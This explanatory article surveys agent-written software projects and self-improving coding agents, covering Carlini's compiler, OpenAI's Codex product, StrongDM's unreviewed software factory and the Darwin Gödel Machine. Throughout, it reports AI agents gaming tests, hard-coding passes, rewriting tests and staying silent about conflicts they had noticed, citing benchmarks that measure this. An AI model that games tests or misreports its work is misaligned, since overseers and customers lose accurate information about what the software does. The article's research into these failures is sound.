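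Carlini had in effect taken over part of the diagnosis. The agents still had to work out why a file failed and fix the compiler, but they could do so only after he had devised a way to find the file.

### What the compiler's tests missed

The torture suite checks that a compiler translates valid programs correctly, but not that it rejects invalid ones, such as a program that gives three numbers to a function that takes two. Zhao and colleagues tried the agents' compiler on the C compiler task in *SpecBench*, where it passed 97.8 per cent of the 46 visible tests and 83.3 per cent of the 299 held-out ones. Nearly all the failures were on invalid programs that it should have rejected. Only 61 of the held-out tests used invalid programs, so it must have accepted most of them. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) independently found the same problem.

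The 83.3 per cent figure probably overstates the compiler's performance, because about half the held-out tests came from the torture suite, which Carlini's agents had already used. Zhao and colleagues also describe the compiler as the product of continuous human supervision, and conclude that even careful human guidance leaves a gap. But Carlini describes agents working without active human intervention. The person supervised the tests, and the gap appeared in areas those tests did not cover.

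Regehr (2026) leads a research group that built two random C program generators. In an earlier trial by someone else, the agents' compiler had mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one and 5 of 101 from the other. Regehr reduced each failing program to a few lines and asked OpenAI's Codex to fix the cause. After 11 repairs, the compiler made no more errors on around 200,000 programs from each generator. Regehr didn't study the quality of the repairs and expects other bugs in parts of C that the generators don't use.

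Lattner (2026), who built the C compiler Clang, read the agents' code and thought that parts of its design aimed at passing tests and would not generalise well, as he wrote in *The Claude C Compiler*. For valid programs, this result makes his view now look too pessimistic, since 11 fixes made such a difference. But Codex could make those fixes only because Regehr had supplied a better evaluator than the one used to develop the compiler.

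### A product with no handwritten code

OpenAI's team had no equivalent of GCC to compare its product with. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how three engineers started from an empty repository in August 2025 with a rule that nobody would write code by hand. The team later grew to seven. After five months, Codex had written about a million lines of code, the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, and hundreds of OpenAI employees had used the product.

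Lopopolo estimates that this took a tenth of the time that handwritten code would have needed, though nobody built a second version by hand to check. In Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, an interview from April 2026, Lopopolo said the first month and a half went ten times more slowly than working alone. When an agent failed, the engineers asked what information or tool it lacked and had Codex build that too.

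Documentation was one of the first things the engineers changed. They had put all their instructions into one long file, which crowded out the task and soon went out of date. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that pointed to a folder of plans, designs and product specifications. Automatic checks confirmed that the documents were current and linked to one another, and a separate agent regularly looked for passages that no longer matched the code. Anything the engineers had agreed in a chat or a meeting had to go into the folder, because the agents couldn't see it anywhere else.

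The team turned many of its preferences into linters, programs that check code against fixed rules. The rules covered which parts of the product could depend on which others, how long a file could be, and how to name things. When an agent's code broke a rule, the error message included instructions for fixing it. The agents could also reproduce bugs and confirm that repairs worked by starting a private copy of the application for each change, clicking through it and reading its logs.

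Agents did most of the reviewing as well. The agent that wrote a change checked it first, then asked other agents for reviews and revised the code until the reviewers were satisfied. People could review a pull request but didn't have to. At first the agents writing the code accepted every comment, so some changes never reached a final version. The team then told the reviewers to favour merging and leave out minor points, and allowed the writers to postpone or reject suggestions. The engineers no longer read most changes before they were merged, but they still decided how strict reviews should be.

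They also blocked fewer changes. When an unreliable test failed, agents often ran it again later, whereas Anderson had spent three days repairing one. Lopopolo argues that waiting is worse than having to correct a mistake when agents produce changes faster than people can review them. That argument is easier to accept for an internal product than for a billing program, where correcting a mistake may involve refunds.

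### The decisions that came back to people

Codex also damaged the codebase gradually by imitating code it found in the repository, including bad code. The engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. They eventually wrote their standards down as rules and set agents to look for violations in the background. A person could review most of the resulting pull requests in under a minute.

People still chose what to work on, turned users' comments into requirements and judged whether the results were good enough. According to Latent Space's interview, a person also decided when to prepare a release and had to approve a smoke test, a quick check of the application's main functions, before the release went out. Most human code review now happened after merging, when Lopopolo read a sample to see where the agents were struggling. By Chen and colleagues' definitions, this puts people on the loop, although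 Lopopolo writes that they "always remain in the loop".

Two kinds of work still needed close attention. Agents struggled to turn a design for something entirely new into a usable prototype, and Lopopolo interrupted them most during the hardest reorganisations of existing code.

People became the bottleneck in other ways. In January, after a new model arrived, output rose from about 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day to between five and ten, and the engineers found switching between so many tasks exhausting. The team built Symphony, a system that assigns tasks to agents and follows each one to completion. When Symphony passed a pull request to a person, they either accepted it or sent it back. If it was sent back, the engineers tried to work out what had gone wrong, and Symphony discarded the work and started again.

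Lopopolo often lost track of what was in the code, and once didn't know that a colleague's agent had replaced a tool everyone was using. The team met for 45 minutes every day to keep up. A commentary on Martin Fowler's website, also called *Harness Engineering*, argues that a harness should direct human attention to where it matters most and doesn't have to eliminate the need for it. OpenAI's team seems to have ended up close to this position, though it was trying to remove itself from as much of the process as possible.

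### When a test is wrong

Both projects relied on agents to treat a passing test as evidence of good work, which is risky if the test is wrong. Suppose one of the billing program's tests still expects the American date order for a British customer. A good agent would leave the test failing and report the mistake. An agent that only tries to pass the tests would make the program use the wrong date order, and with nobody reading the code, the company might not find out until customers complained.

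Carlini had already helped to measure how often this happens. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in two programming benchmarks to contradict the specification, so that a model could pass only by violating it. The researchers told the models to put the specification first and to stop if a test was flawed. With one expected result changed per task, GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the tasks from real repositories but only 2.9 per cent of those based on self-contained puzzles.

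The researchers then tried several ways to bring the rates down, using tests that contradicted one another as well as the specification.

| Change | Tasks | Model | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Puzzles | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | Real repositories | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Real repositories | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
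| A way to stop and call a person | Real repositories | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| A way to stop and call a person | Real repositories | o3 | 49% | 12% |

On real repositories, letting OpenAI's models hand a task back reduced violations far more than telling them to behave, but this option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Hiding the tests reduced violations almost to zero, but the models then did worse on ordinary tasks. Carlini could hardly have hidden the compiler's tests, since the agents used them to decide what to do next. Giving models read-only access to the tests was a reasonable compromise because it restored their ordinary performance and prevented some violations.

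Zhong and colleagues also asked Claude models to spot the violations. The models caught 86 to 89 per cent on the puzzles but only 42 to 65 per cent on real repositories. Newer models may well do better, but a team that relies on agents to review other agents would want to measure the detection rate for itself.

More recent models differ widely in how often they game tests. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave five models 20 small tasks in which one test contradicted the specification. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never gamed the tests. GPT-5.6 did so in 86 per cent of attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65 per cent. Two models added later had rates of 69 and 100 per cent.

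These rates partly reflect unclear instructions. The researchers told the models to follow the specification, but also said that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. When they added one sentence saying that the specification took priority, no gaming occurred in 280 further attempts. The models' failure to report the conflict is harder to excuse. GPT-5.6, Qwen and DeepSeek identified it in their reasoning in 95 per cent of cases, but clearly reported it in only 27 per cent. An engineer who knew about the conflict could have quickly corrected the test.

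A test can also be misleading without contradicting anything. In an earlier study that Zhao and colleagues include with *SpecBench*, agents tried to improve code's performance on a visible score. In 73.8 per cent of cases involving code for graphics processors, and 46.8 per cent of those involving other algorithms, the visible score improved but performance on a more realistic hidden test did not. For the graphics code, the gap between apparent and real success widened from 26.4 per cent after 10 steps to 57.8 per cent after 100. These figures include cases where agents improved the score without cheating but the gain didn't carry over to the hidden test, so they aren't comparable with the rates for contradictory tests.

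Choosing between versions by their visible test scores can lead to sound work being discarded for something worse. In *SpecBench*, the search that produced the "compiler" that had memorised its test inputs had already produced a real one. The real compiler passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the held-out tests. The search discarded it for the fake, which passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the held-out tests.

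### Whether a compiler is too easy

A compiler is an unusually convenient project for agents. C has a written standard, and the agents could check their compiler against GCC on almost any valid program. Lattner adds that compilers give clear feedback and that their designers have published decades of work. Carlini calls the project a clean-room implementation because the agents had no internet access, but Lattner considers the code of GCC and LLVM, another well-known compiler project, clearly part of the model's training data. The model had therefore probably learned a good deal about how others had solved the same problems.

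The billing company has no second program that already correctly identifies which customers owe a late fee. Lattner makes a related point about invention: "There is no test suite for an idea that does not exist."

OpenAI's product partly answers the objection, because its engineers had to decide what good work was as they went along. But outsiders have tested the compiler in several ways, while OpenAI has published no comparable test of its product or count of the product's faults. The product started from an empty repository, and Lopopolo warns against assuming that the method will work elsewhere without a similar investment. The team also does not know whether a code base written entirely by agents will stay coherent over several years.

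Later benchmarks suggest that a clear reference isn't enough. *ProgramBench* (2026) asked models to rebuild 200 existing programs from scratch, so a correct version of each already existed. The best model on this measure, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95 per cent of the tests on only 3.0 per cent of the programs. Newer models should do better, but a benchmark also has no researcher to notice where the agents are stuck and build them a new test. When the three stronger models had internet access, AI judges flagged cheating on 20 to 36 per cent of tasks, though the judges disagreed on 40 to 57 per cent.

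More tests don't reliably help either. Zhao and colleagues gave agents extra visible tests that, like the held-out tests, combined several features. This cut the gap between visible and held-out scores from 35 percentage points to 9 on a database task, but widened it by 25 points on the C compiler task, apparently because the agents struggled to meet so many demands at once. Carlini had added tests in response to particular mistakes, which may work better but requires someone to keep watching the agents.

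## StrongDM: software that no person reviews

OpenAI's engineers had stopped reading most code before it merged, though Lopopolo still read a sample afterwards. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a team at StrongDM, which sells software for controlling who can use a company's systems, whose rules forbid people to write or review code. These rules put the team at the top level of Shapiro's scale, the "dark software factory".

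Justin McCarthy, StrongDM's co-founder and chief technology officer, started the team on 14 July 2025 with Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan. In late 2024 he had noticed that agents using a new version of Claude 3.5 tended to improve a program the longer they worked on it, whereas earlier models had accumulated mistakes until the program broke. *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) describes a visit in October 2025, when the team could already demonstrate its own coding agent, imitations of half a dozen outside services and many simulated users. The software under test managed people's permissions across several connected services, so a mistake could give the wrong person access.

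### Scenarios in place of tests

The team made almost no progress building software without handwritten code until it added tests, and then the agents began to take shortcuts. For example, if a test checks that a manager may open a certain file and expects the answer "true", an agent can pass it by replacing the whole permission check with "return true", which lets everybody open everything. An agent can also rewrite a test stored in the code base to match faulty code.

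McCarthy's team turned to what it calls scenarios, each a story about something a user wants to do, from start to finish. The team often kept them outside the code base, where the coding agents couldn't see them. A scenario for the billing program might be: "A British customer agrees to pay by 03/04/2026, pays on 2 April and is charged no late fee."

According to StrongDM's *The Principles*, work starts from a "seed", which may be a full specification, a few sentences, a screenshot or an existing program. Agents write the code, the factory runs it through the scenarios, and some of the output goes back to the agents for another attempt. The loop continues until the scenarios pass and keep passing. An AI judge assesses the runs because much of the team's software contains AI agents, and two good answers from such software may be worded very differently.

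StrongDM compares its scenarios to held-out tests, but they aren't fully held out, because they determine when the agents can stop. A company could check whether the code merely fits those scenarios by keeping a second set and running it only once, just before release.

### Imitations of Okta and Slack

The permissions software had to work with services such as Okta, which manages employees' logins, and Slack. Those services limit how many requests a customer can send, and heavy test traffic can look like an attack. The team therefore had agents build what it calls the Digital Twin Universe, a set of replicas of Okta, Slack, Jira, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets.

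As Willison understood the method, the team gave an agent the full public documentation for a service's API (the commands that other programs use to communicate with it) and had the agent build a replica that responded in the same way. Taylor added a more demanding target. He wanted the replica to work perfectly with the most popular client libraries, the ready-made code that programmers usually use to connect to these services. According to StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe*, the team also compared each replica with the live service until it found no more differences.

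With the replicas, the factory could run thousands of scenarios an hour and repeat any of them under identical conditions. It could also simulate failures that would be dangerous to cause in a live service.

However, a mistake in a replica can carry over into the software. If the imitation Slack accepts a request that the real one refuses, the software may pass every scenario and then fail for customers. In *Software factories and the agentic moment*, a Hacker News discussion of McCarthy's post, a commenter argued that replicas only push the problem back a layer. Comparing the replicas with the live services is a reasonable answer, but the team has to keep doing it because the real services change. A later guide, *How to Build Your Own Software Factory* (Chauhan, 2026), lists replicas that gradually drift from the real service among the ways a factory can fail.

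### Measuring satisfaction

McCarthy defines satisfaction as the share of observed runs, across all scenarios, that would likely satisfy the user. Suppose the billing company has 50 scenarios and runs each one 200 times, for a total of 10,000 runs. If a perfect judge would find that 9,000 of them satisfy the user, the true score is 90 per cent.

The AI judge is not perfect. Say it wrongly fails 2 per cent of the good runs and wrongly passes 30 per cent of the bad ones. It then passes 8,820 good runs and 300 bad ones, and reports satisfaction of 91.2 per cent. In general, if p is the true score, a is the share of good runs that the judge fails and b is the share of bad runs that it passes:

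reported score = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

A company that knows a and b can calculate the true score: p = (0.912 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.02 − 0.30) = 0.90.

This correction fails once agents start acting on the results. Suppose they repair the faults behind all 700 bad runs that the judge caught and break nothing else, leaving 9,700 good runs and 300 bad ones. The judge passes all 300 bad runs, because they are the kind it can't detect, and it reports 98.1 per cent when the true score is 97. Correcting the new score with the old error rates gives just over 100 per cent, so the company would conclude that no bad runs remained. To avoid this, people would have to check a fresh sample of runs after each round and measure the judge's errors again.

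An average can also hide repeated failures in one scenario. If 200 of the 300 bad runs came from the scenario about the late fee, the program would fail that British customer every time while the company reported a score of 98.1 per cent. McCarthy doesn't give a minimum score for release or explain whether some scenarios count for more than others.

### The work left to people

According to StrongDM, people define what the system should do, the scenarios it must handle and the constraints that matter. The three engineers also designed the factory, including the replicas and the judging method. A caption in McCarthy's post mentions "synthetic scenario curation", which suggests that models drafted at least some of the scenarios and people selected and edited them.

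When the output was wrong, people were supposed to correct the factory rather than the code. Chauhan gives two examples: if code passes its checks but breaks the behaviour that users wanted, the scenario was too weak, and if an agent makes a reckless edit, its tools allow it too much freedom. Chauhan also insists that an agent must be able to finish by reporting that no change is needed, since otherwise it may invent a bug to repair. Abnormal's first pilot had much the same problem.

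The agents worked alone only on tasks that somebody had already specified completely. StrongDM's *Shift Work* gives two examples: implementing a published technical standard that comes with its own tests, and rewriting an old program in another language. For a new system, people still worked out what they wanted in conversation with an agent. One Hacker News commenter called the factory "sleight of hand" because people manage the specifications and scenarios much as programmers manage code. That is a fair objection to the claim that development has become non-interactive, but the change isn't trivial, because a scenario is far shorter than the code it tests and a customer could read it.

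The team's later advice allows for more human approval. Chauhan prefers a factory that lets obvious changes through and holds risky ones until a person has looked at them. The specification for Attractor, the team's coding agent, includes points where a person can intervene, and at least four of the 18 implementations listed on StrongDM's *Attractor* page are advertised as having such points.

### Whether anyone needs to read the code

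The practical case for the rule is that people can't read code as fast as agents write it. In *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, Osmani identifies review as the one expensive step that won't scale. A company may also lose less than it seems by dropping human review, if its reviewers approve changes as quickly as the Sentry employee did.

A more principled argument is that users depend on what software does and never see the code. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026) proposes tests so rigorous that people can treat the code as a black box. These tests have to check real-world results that the agent can't fake, such as whether the customer's card was charged. Willison likens StrongDM's scenarios to an outside team of testers, which is an expensive but very effective way to find faults.

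*The Kitchen Loop* also cites research from 2025 in which 69 per cent of professional developers carefully reviewed every change an agent made, and another study in which 36 per cent of people who generated code with AI skipped quality checks entirely. Hidden scenarios would be a clear improvement on skipping checks.

The most serious objection is that the judge may make the same mistakes as the coding agent. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* argues that human testers are useful because they make different assumptions from the person who wrote the code, and that much of this difference disappears when similar models write and test the code. If the coding agent misreads the British date, for example, the judge may misread it too.

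There is good evidence that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges and calculated that the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

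Adding more judges wouldn't help much. Under the standard formula, n judges whose errors have pairwise correlation r are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With r at 0.21, ten judges are equivalent to about 3.5, and adding more can never raise that above about 4.8. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that agents should replace human reviewers, acknowledges that a model may overlook the kinds of flaw it tends to write, and recommends requiring several independent agents to agree. Correlated errors weaken that remedy. Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of trusted examples to find out which mistakes the judges share.

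StrongDM mixes models from different companies. Its *Weather Report* (2026), a log of the models it uses, shows that in February an OpenAI model wrote most of the code and Anthropic's Claude Opus criticised it. This should reduce shared errors, but probably won't eliminate them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even two different kinds of AI judge tended to be wrong in the same places. By 28 September the log listed Claude Opus 5.5 for designing the architecture of user interfaces, criticising architecture and reviewing security, so the model could be assessing its own designs.

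Scenarios also miss cases nobody thought of, which is a particular problem for security software because attackers look for things no user would do. One Hacker News commenter gave the example of SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary form, and argued that a tester would not think to try this without some understanding of the code. StrongDM's principles recommend adversarial testing, and the factory uses a model to review security, so it doesn't rely on user stories alone. A former customer in the same discussion was unpersuaded and said they would never recommend the company again.

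The method may also be expensive. McCarthy says a team spending less than $1,000 per engineer per day on tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, has room for improvement. Willison puts this at $20,000 a month per engineer and finds the method much less interesting at that price. McCarthy's figure is a target, though, and the post doesn't disclose what the team spent. Another commenter warned that code nobody inspects becomes messy, and that agents then use more tokens to change it.

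PostHog's *Can software factories actually work?* reports a broader criticism by Dex Horthy, chief executive of the software company HumanLayer, who argues that no amount of work on the harness will make such factories succeed at scale. Osmani favours a "lights-on" factory, in which agents do much of the work but people shape and steer it and approve the results.

### No defect figures and a new owner

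StrongDM's account of the factory includes no figures for defects, security flaws or outages, though such data could settle part of this argument. It also does not compare the factory with a team that reviews its code. Several Hacker News commenters complained about the lack of evidence, and one asked how often the models had departed from the specification.

The team has released some material that others can examine. CXDB, which stores agents' conversations and tool results, has about 32,000 lines of code. When Willison looked at Attractor's public repository, it contained only three specification documents, with a suggestion that readers have a coding agent build the program from them. StrongDM's *AttractorBench* describes the team's benchmark for how well agents do this. The benchmark's main tests cover only 19 to 30 per cent of the requirements, depending on the part of the system, and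 in late February StrongDM did not yet consider the scores valid for ranking agents. The scores also do not measure the reliability of the factory's own products, because they come from other agents' attempts to implement the specification.

Delinea (2026), another company that sells access controls, announced on 15 January that it had agreed to buy StrongDM, three weeks before McCarthy published the rules. It completed the purchase on 5 March, according to BriefGlance's *Delinea Acquires StrongDM to Fortify AI Agent Security with Continuous Authorization*. The factory's log of models was still receiving updates in late September.

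McCarthy now runs a company called Diffusion and, according to a speaker profile on Sched, builds software factories for "high-consequence settings". Delinea has joined with Yubico, which makes physical security keys, to offer a product for AI software factories that requires a verified person to authorise high-consequence actions and the deployment of new code. The product is compatible with StrongDM's rules because that person could approve a release without reading the code, but it lets them block the software before it reaches customers.

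## The Darwin Gödel Machine: agents that rewrite themselves against a fixed evaluator

When StrongDM's factory produced bad software, people were supposed to correct the factory. In some research systems, agents do part of this job by rewriting their own harness and testing each new version on a benchmark. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues described in May 2025, uses a similar search to improve other programs. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that runs any version and returns a score. AlphaEvolve takes an earlier version from its database, shows it to a Gemini model with some other good versions, and asks for changes. It scores the result and stores it for later rounds to build on.

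One of the resulting programs helps assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Its evaluator was a simulator that replayed past workloads. Once in use, the program recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise have sat idle. Measurements from the live data centres matched the simulator's results, so the improvement was not a quirk of the evaluator.

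### One cycle of the Darwin machine

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent edits its own code to improve itself. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes its name from Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Nobody can prove this for most changes to an AI agent, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested each new version on a benchmark instead.

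The agents could change only their harness, because the AI models inside it stayed the same. The first agent was deliberately simple, with one tool for running commands and another that could view or overwrite files only in full.

The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only this one. Each cycle begins with a random choice of parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few working children have better odds. An agent's weight in the draw is:

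weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here α is the share of benchmark tasks the agent solved, and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solved 50 per cent of the tasks and has four such children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10. One that solved 30 per cent but has no children gets about 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to choose the weaker agent.

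OpenAI's o1 model then reads the parent's code and the record of a task the parent failed, diagnoses the problem, and proposes one general improvement, written like a GitHub issue. The parent makes this change to its own code, which produces a child. On SWE-bench, o1 also saw the benchmark's private tests, so it could in principle have passed on the answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of this.

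The system then tests the child on ten benchmark tasks to check whether it can still edit code, and on 50 more if it passes. On SWE-bench, the strongest agents attempted another 140. The system stores every child that runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent, and discards the rest.

### Gains and controls

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 cycles, each producing one new agent. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent, close to the 51.0 per cent that the best independently checked open-source agent achieved on the same 200 tasks. On 50 tasks from Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent.

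These figures are somewhat inflated, because the same tasks had guided the search. On the full Polyglot benchmark of 225 tasks, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

A good engineer might have made many of the same changes. The agents learned to view selected lines of a file and to replace a short passage without rewriting the rest. They also began to make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best. One change made the agent try again if its solution was empty or altered only test files.

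To find out which parts of the system mattered, Zhang and colleagues removed or altered them one at a time.

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive helped. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their parents, and a system that always built on the current best agent would probably have abandoned that line.

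The evidence that the agents became better at changing themselves is weaker. When the original agent made every change, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, so most of the 30-point gain did not require this improvement. Some of the remaining 11 points may reflect extra spending, since the full system cost more than twice as much to run as this control, which cost about $10,000. A more direct sign of better self-editing is that 51.3 per cent of the full system's children could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent when the original agent made every change.

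Small differences could also be due to chance. Three runs on Polyglot had a mean of 40.7 per cent and a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but Zhang and colleagues report no repeat runs for SWE-bench.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents with high scores, on the assumption that they will produce better children. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos et al., 2026) questions this assumption. A high-scoring agent might rely on a narrow trick that gives its children nothing to build on, while a mediocre agent might have a well-organised harness that is easy to improve.

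The measure proposed in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* therefore combines the results of an agent's descendants. The system adds up the successes and failures of the agent and everything descended from it, and calculates:

pooled rate = successes / (successes + failures)

Suppose agent A solved 12 of 20 tasks, and its three children solved 5, 4 and 3 of 20. Together, A and its children solved 24 of 80, or 30 per cent. Agent B solved only 8 of 20, but its three children solved 11, 12 and 13, which gives a pooled rate of 44 of 80, or 55 per cent. The Darwin machine would choose A as a parent about 2.7 times as often as B, if all the children could still edit code. The Huxley machine would strongly favour B.

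The Huxley machine chooses an agent by drawing a random value for each one from a probability distribution based on its family's successes and failures, then picking the highest draw (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Mendel Gödel Machine*). The draws vary widely when there are few results, so a new agent can be chosen even if another has a higher success rate. The machine also decides at each step whether to create another child or test an existing agent on one more task, so it can stop spending money on agents that look hopeless.

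Pooling gives a descendant tested on 60 tasks six times the weight of one tested on 10, so a family's rate depends partly on which members the system has selected for testing.

There is also a theoretical argument for the measure. According to *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), a system that knew every agent's true pooled rate could carry out Schmidhuber's original idea, provided the standard for judging agents never changed. But a real system has only estimates from a limited number of tests.

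### Rewriting the procedure that proposes changes

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the instructions that told o1 how to diagnose a failure and propose an improvement, and the agents could not change them. This worked for coding because an agent that gets better at programming should also get better at editing its own program, an advantage that an agent learning to write better poems would not have.

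*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the proposing procedure editable too. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent reads past results and rewrites the program, including its own code. The meta agent starts with very little guidance. It is told where the code and earlier results are and how many cycles remain, and it may change any part of the program.

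On the full Polyglot benchmark, hyperagents improved from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent, slightly below the Darwin Gödel Machine's final score. The more interesting tests were outside coding. In one, agents predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In the other, they wrote the reward function, the scoring rule a simulated four-legged robot uses to learn a movement. Zhang and colleagues ran each version five times, which is unusual in this field. Chen and colleagues found that only 22 per cent of 90 studies of self-improving systems had checked two or more reruns of the whole process.

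The median score for predicting acceptance rose from 0 to 0.710 on held-out papers. The first agent scored 0 because it failed to give its answers in the required format, so some of the gain came from learning how to submit an answer. On the robot task, the score rose from 0.060 to 0.372.

When the researchers stopped the meta agent from changing, the medians were only 0 and 0.213. The original Darwin Gödel Machine scored 0 on both tasks, but reached 0.590 and 0.348 after people rewrote its instructions for each task. The differences between those two higher scores and the hyperagents' were not statistically significant, so the editable procedure matched manual adaptation of the older system but did not clearly surpass it.

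Some of the meta agents' additions recorded scores over time, along with explanations and plans for later cycles. In one entry, a meta agent wrote that the latest paper reviewer was accepting 94 per cent of papers and that its accuracy had fallen to 52 per cent. The agent attributed this to an earlier change that had overcorrected, and set out stricter grounds for rejection.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the meta agents had learned something general by moving them to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Each meta agent had 50 cycles to improve the same simple task agent and could not change itself. The original meta agent achieved a median score of 0, while those trained on tasks involving papers and robots achieved 0.620. Moving only the trained task agents gave a gain of 0.100, so the useful knowledge was mostly in the meta agents' procedure for making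 changes.

This is good evidence that the procedure improved, because the earlier and later versions started from the same task agent and ran for the same number of cycles. But the advantage may mainly be speed. In a longer experiment, where the meta agents could keep changing, hyperagents with earlier training reached 0.640 after 200 cycles and those without it reached 0.610, a difference that was also not statistically significant.

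### What stayed fixed

These systems gave agents progressively more to edit, but people kept control of the standard for success.

| System | What the AI could change | What people kept fixed |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Marked parts of a program for a particular problem | Evaluator |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools, instructions and workflow | Benchmark, scoring, choice of parents, archive rules and diagnosis instructions |
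| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agent's own code | Benchmark, scoring and choice of parents |
| Hyperagents | The agent and the procedure that proposes changes | Tasks, scoring and, in the main experiments, choice of parents |

"Choice of parents" here means the rule for choosing them, which a program then applied without human input. Zhang and colleagues also made this rule editable in a preliminary experiment with hyperagents, but kept it fixed in the main experiments to isolate the effect of the agents' changes to themselves.

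*From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine's division of work as human-seeded and AI-expanded. People supplied the first agent, its tools, the benchmark, the rules of the search and an isolated environment (a sandbox) that limits what the agents' code can affect. The AI models then diagnosed failures, wrote the changes and produced the next generation of agents.

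No person approved each new agent before it entered the archive. The researchers were on the loop: they monitored the agents and their code changes and kept a record of every agent's ancestry. They did not use the results in real software projects, so a mistake in the archive could waste money or mislead later agents, but it could not affect customers.

Reward hacking can occur even when the evaluator is fixed. Some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's runs raised the score without producing the intended ability, and this happened more often when agents could see the code that checked them. Iacob and colleagues later let a system replace its evaluators as well.

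### Transfer to other tasks and models

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the Darwin Gödel Machine's improvements carried over to other tasks by running the agent evolved on each of its two benchmarks on the other. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, close to the 30.7 per cent scored by the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. The Polyglot agent scored 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench, only 4.5 points above the starting agent.

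The difference in the tasks may explain this. A SWE-bench repair can involve several files in a large project, while a Polyglot exercise mostly involves writing one file. An agent that learns to handle large projects can use many of the same skills on small exercises, but an agent that works only on the exercises has little reason to learn to navigate a large project.

Changing the underlying model also gave mixed results. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 59.5 per cent on that benchmark, compared with 19.0 per cent for the starting agent. On Polyglot, the evolved agent gained 16.5 points with o3-mini, the model used in the search, but just over one point, or about three tasks out of 225, with either Claude model. Zhang and colleagues take the Polyglot results as evidence that the improvements generalise across models, but gains this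 small hardly support that.

Liu and colleagues more recently tested their Mendel Gödel Machine, which keeps the Huxley machine's search but gives the agent more to learn from. An agent can still study one failed attempt, but it can also compare its own attempts at two tasks, which can reveal a recurring weakness. It can also compare its failure with another agent's attempt at the same task. If the other agent succeeded, the difference between the two attempts suggests what to change.

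Both searches started from the same agent, used the same open model from Alibaba's Qwen team, and had 200 evaluations. The researchers then froze the best agents and tested them on two other benchmarks.

| Agent | Polyglot (60 search tasks) | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 50.8% | 16.7% | 41.7% |
| Best agent from the Huxley machine | 77.9% | 13.3% | 43.3% |
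| Best agent from the Mendel machine | 93.2% | 26.7% | 55.0% |

The agents' gains on the Polyglot tasks that guided their search mostly did not carry over to the held-out benchmarks. The Mendel agent gained 42.4 points on Polyglot but only 10.0 and 13.3 points on the held-out benchmarks. The Huxley agent gained 27.1 points on Polyglot, but lost 3.4 points on one held-out benchmark and gained 1.6 on the other.

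Some of the shortfall may reflect the new benchmarks rather than the agents. SWE-bench Pro's tasks are much harder, and OpenAI's audit found that some are broken, which limits how much any agent can gain. The percentages suggest that Liu and colleagues used about 60 tasks from each benchmark. The Mendel agent would then have gained six tasks on one benchmark and eight on the other, while the Huxley agent would have lost two and gained one. Liu and colleagues could afford few independent runs, so it is uncertain how much better the Mendel agent's skills transfer.

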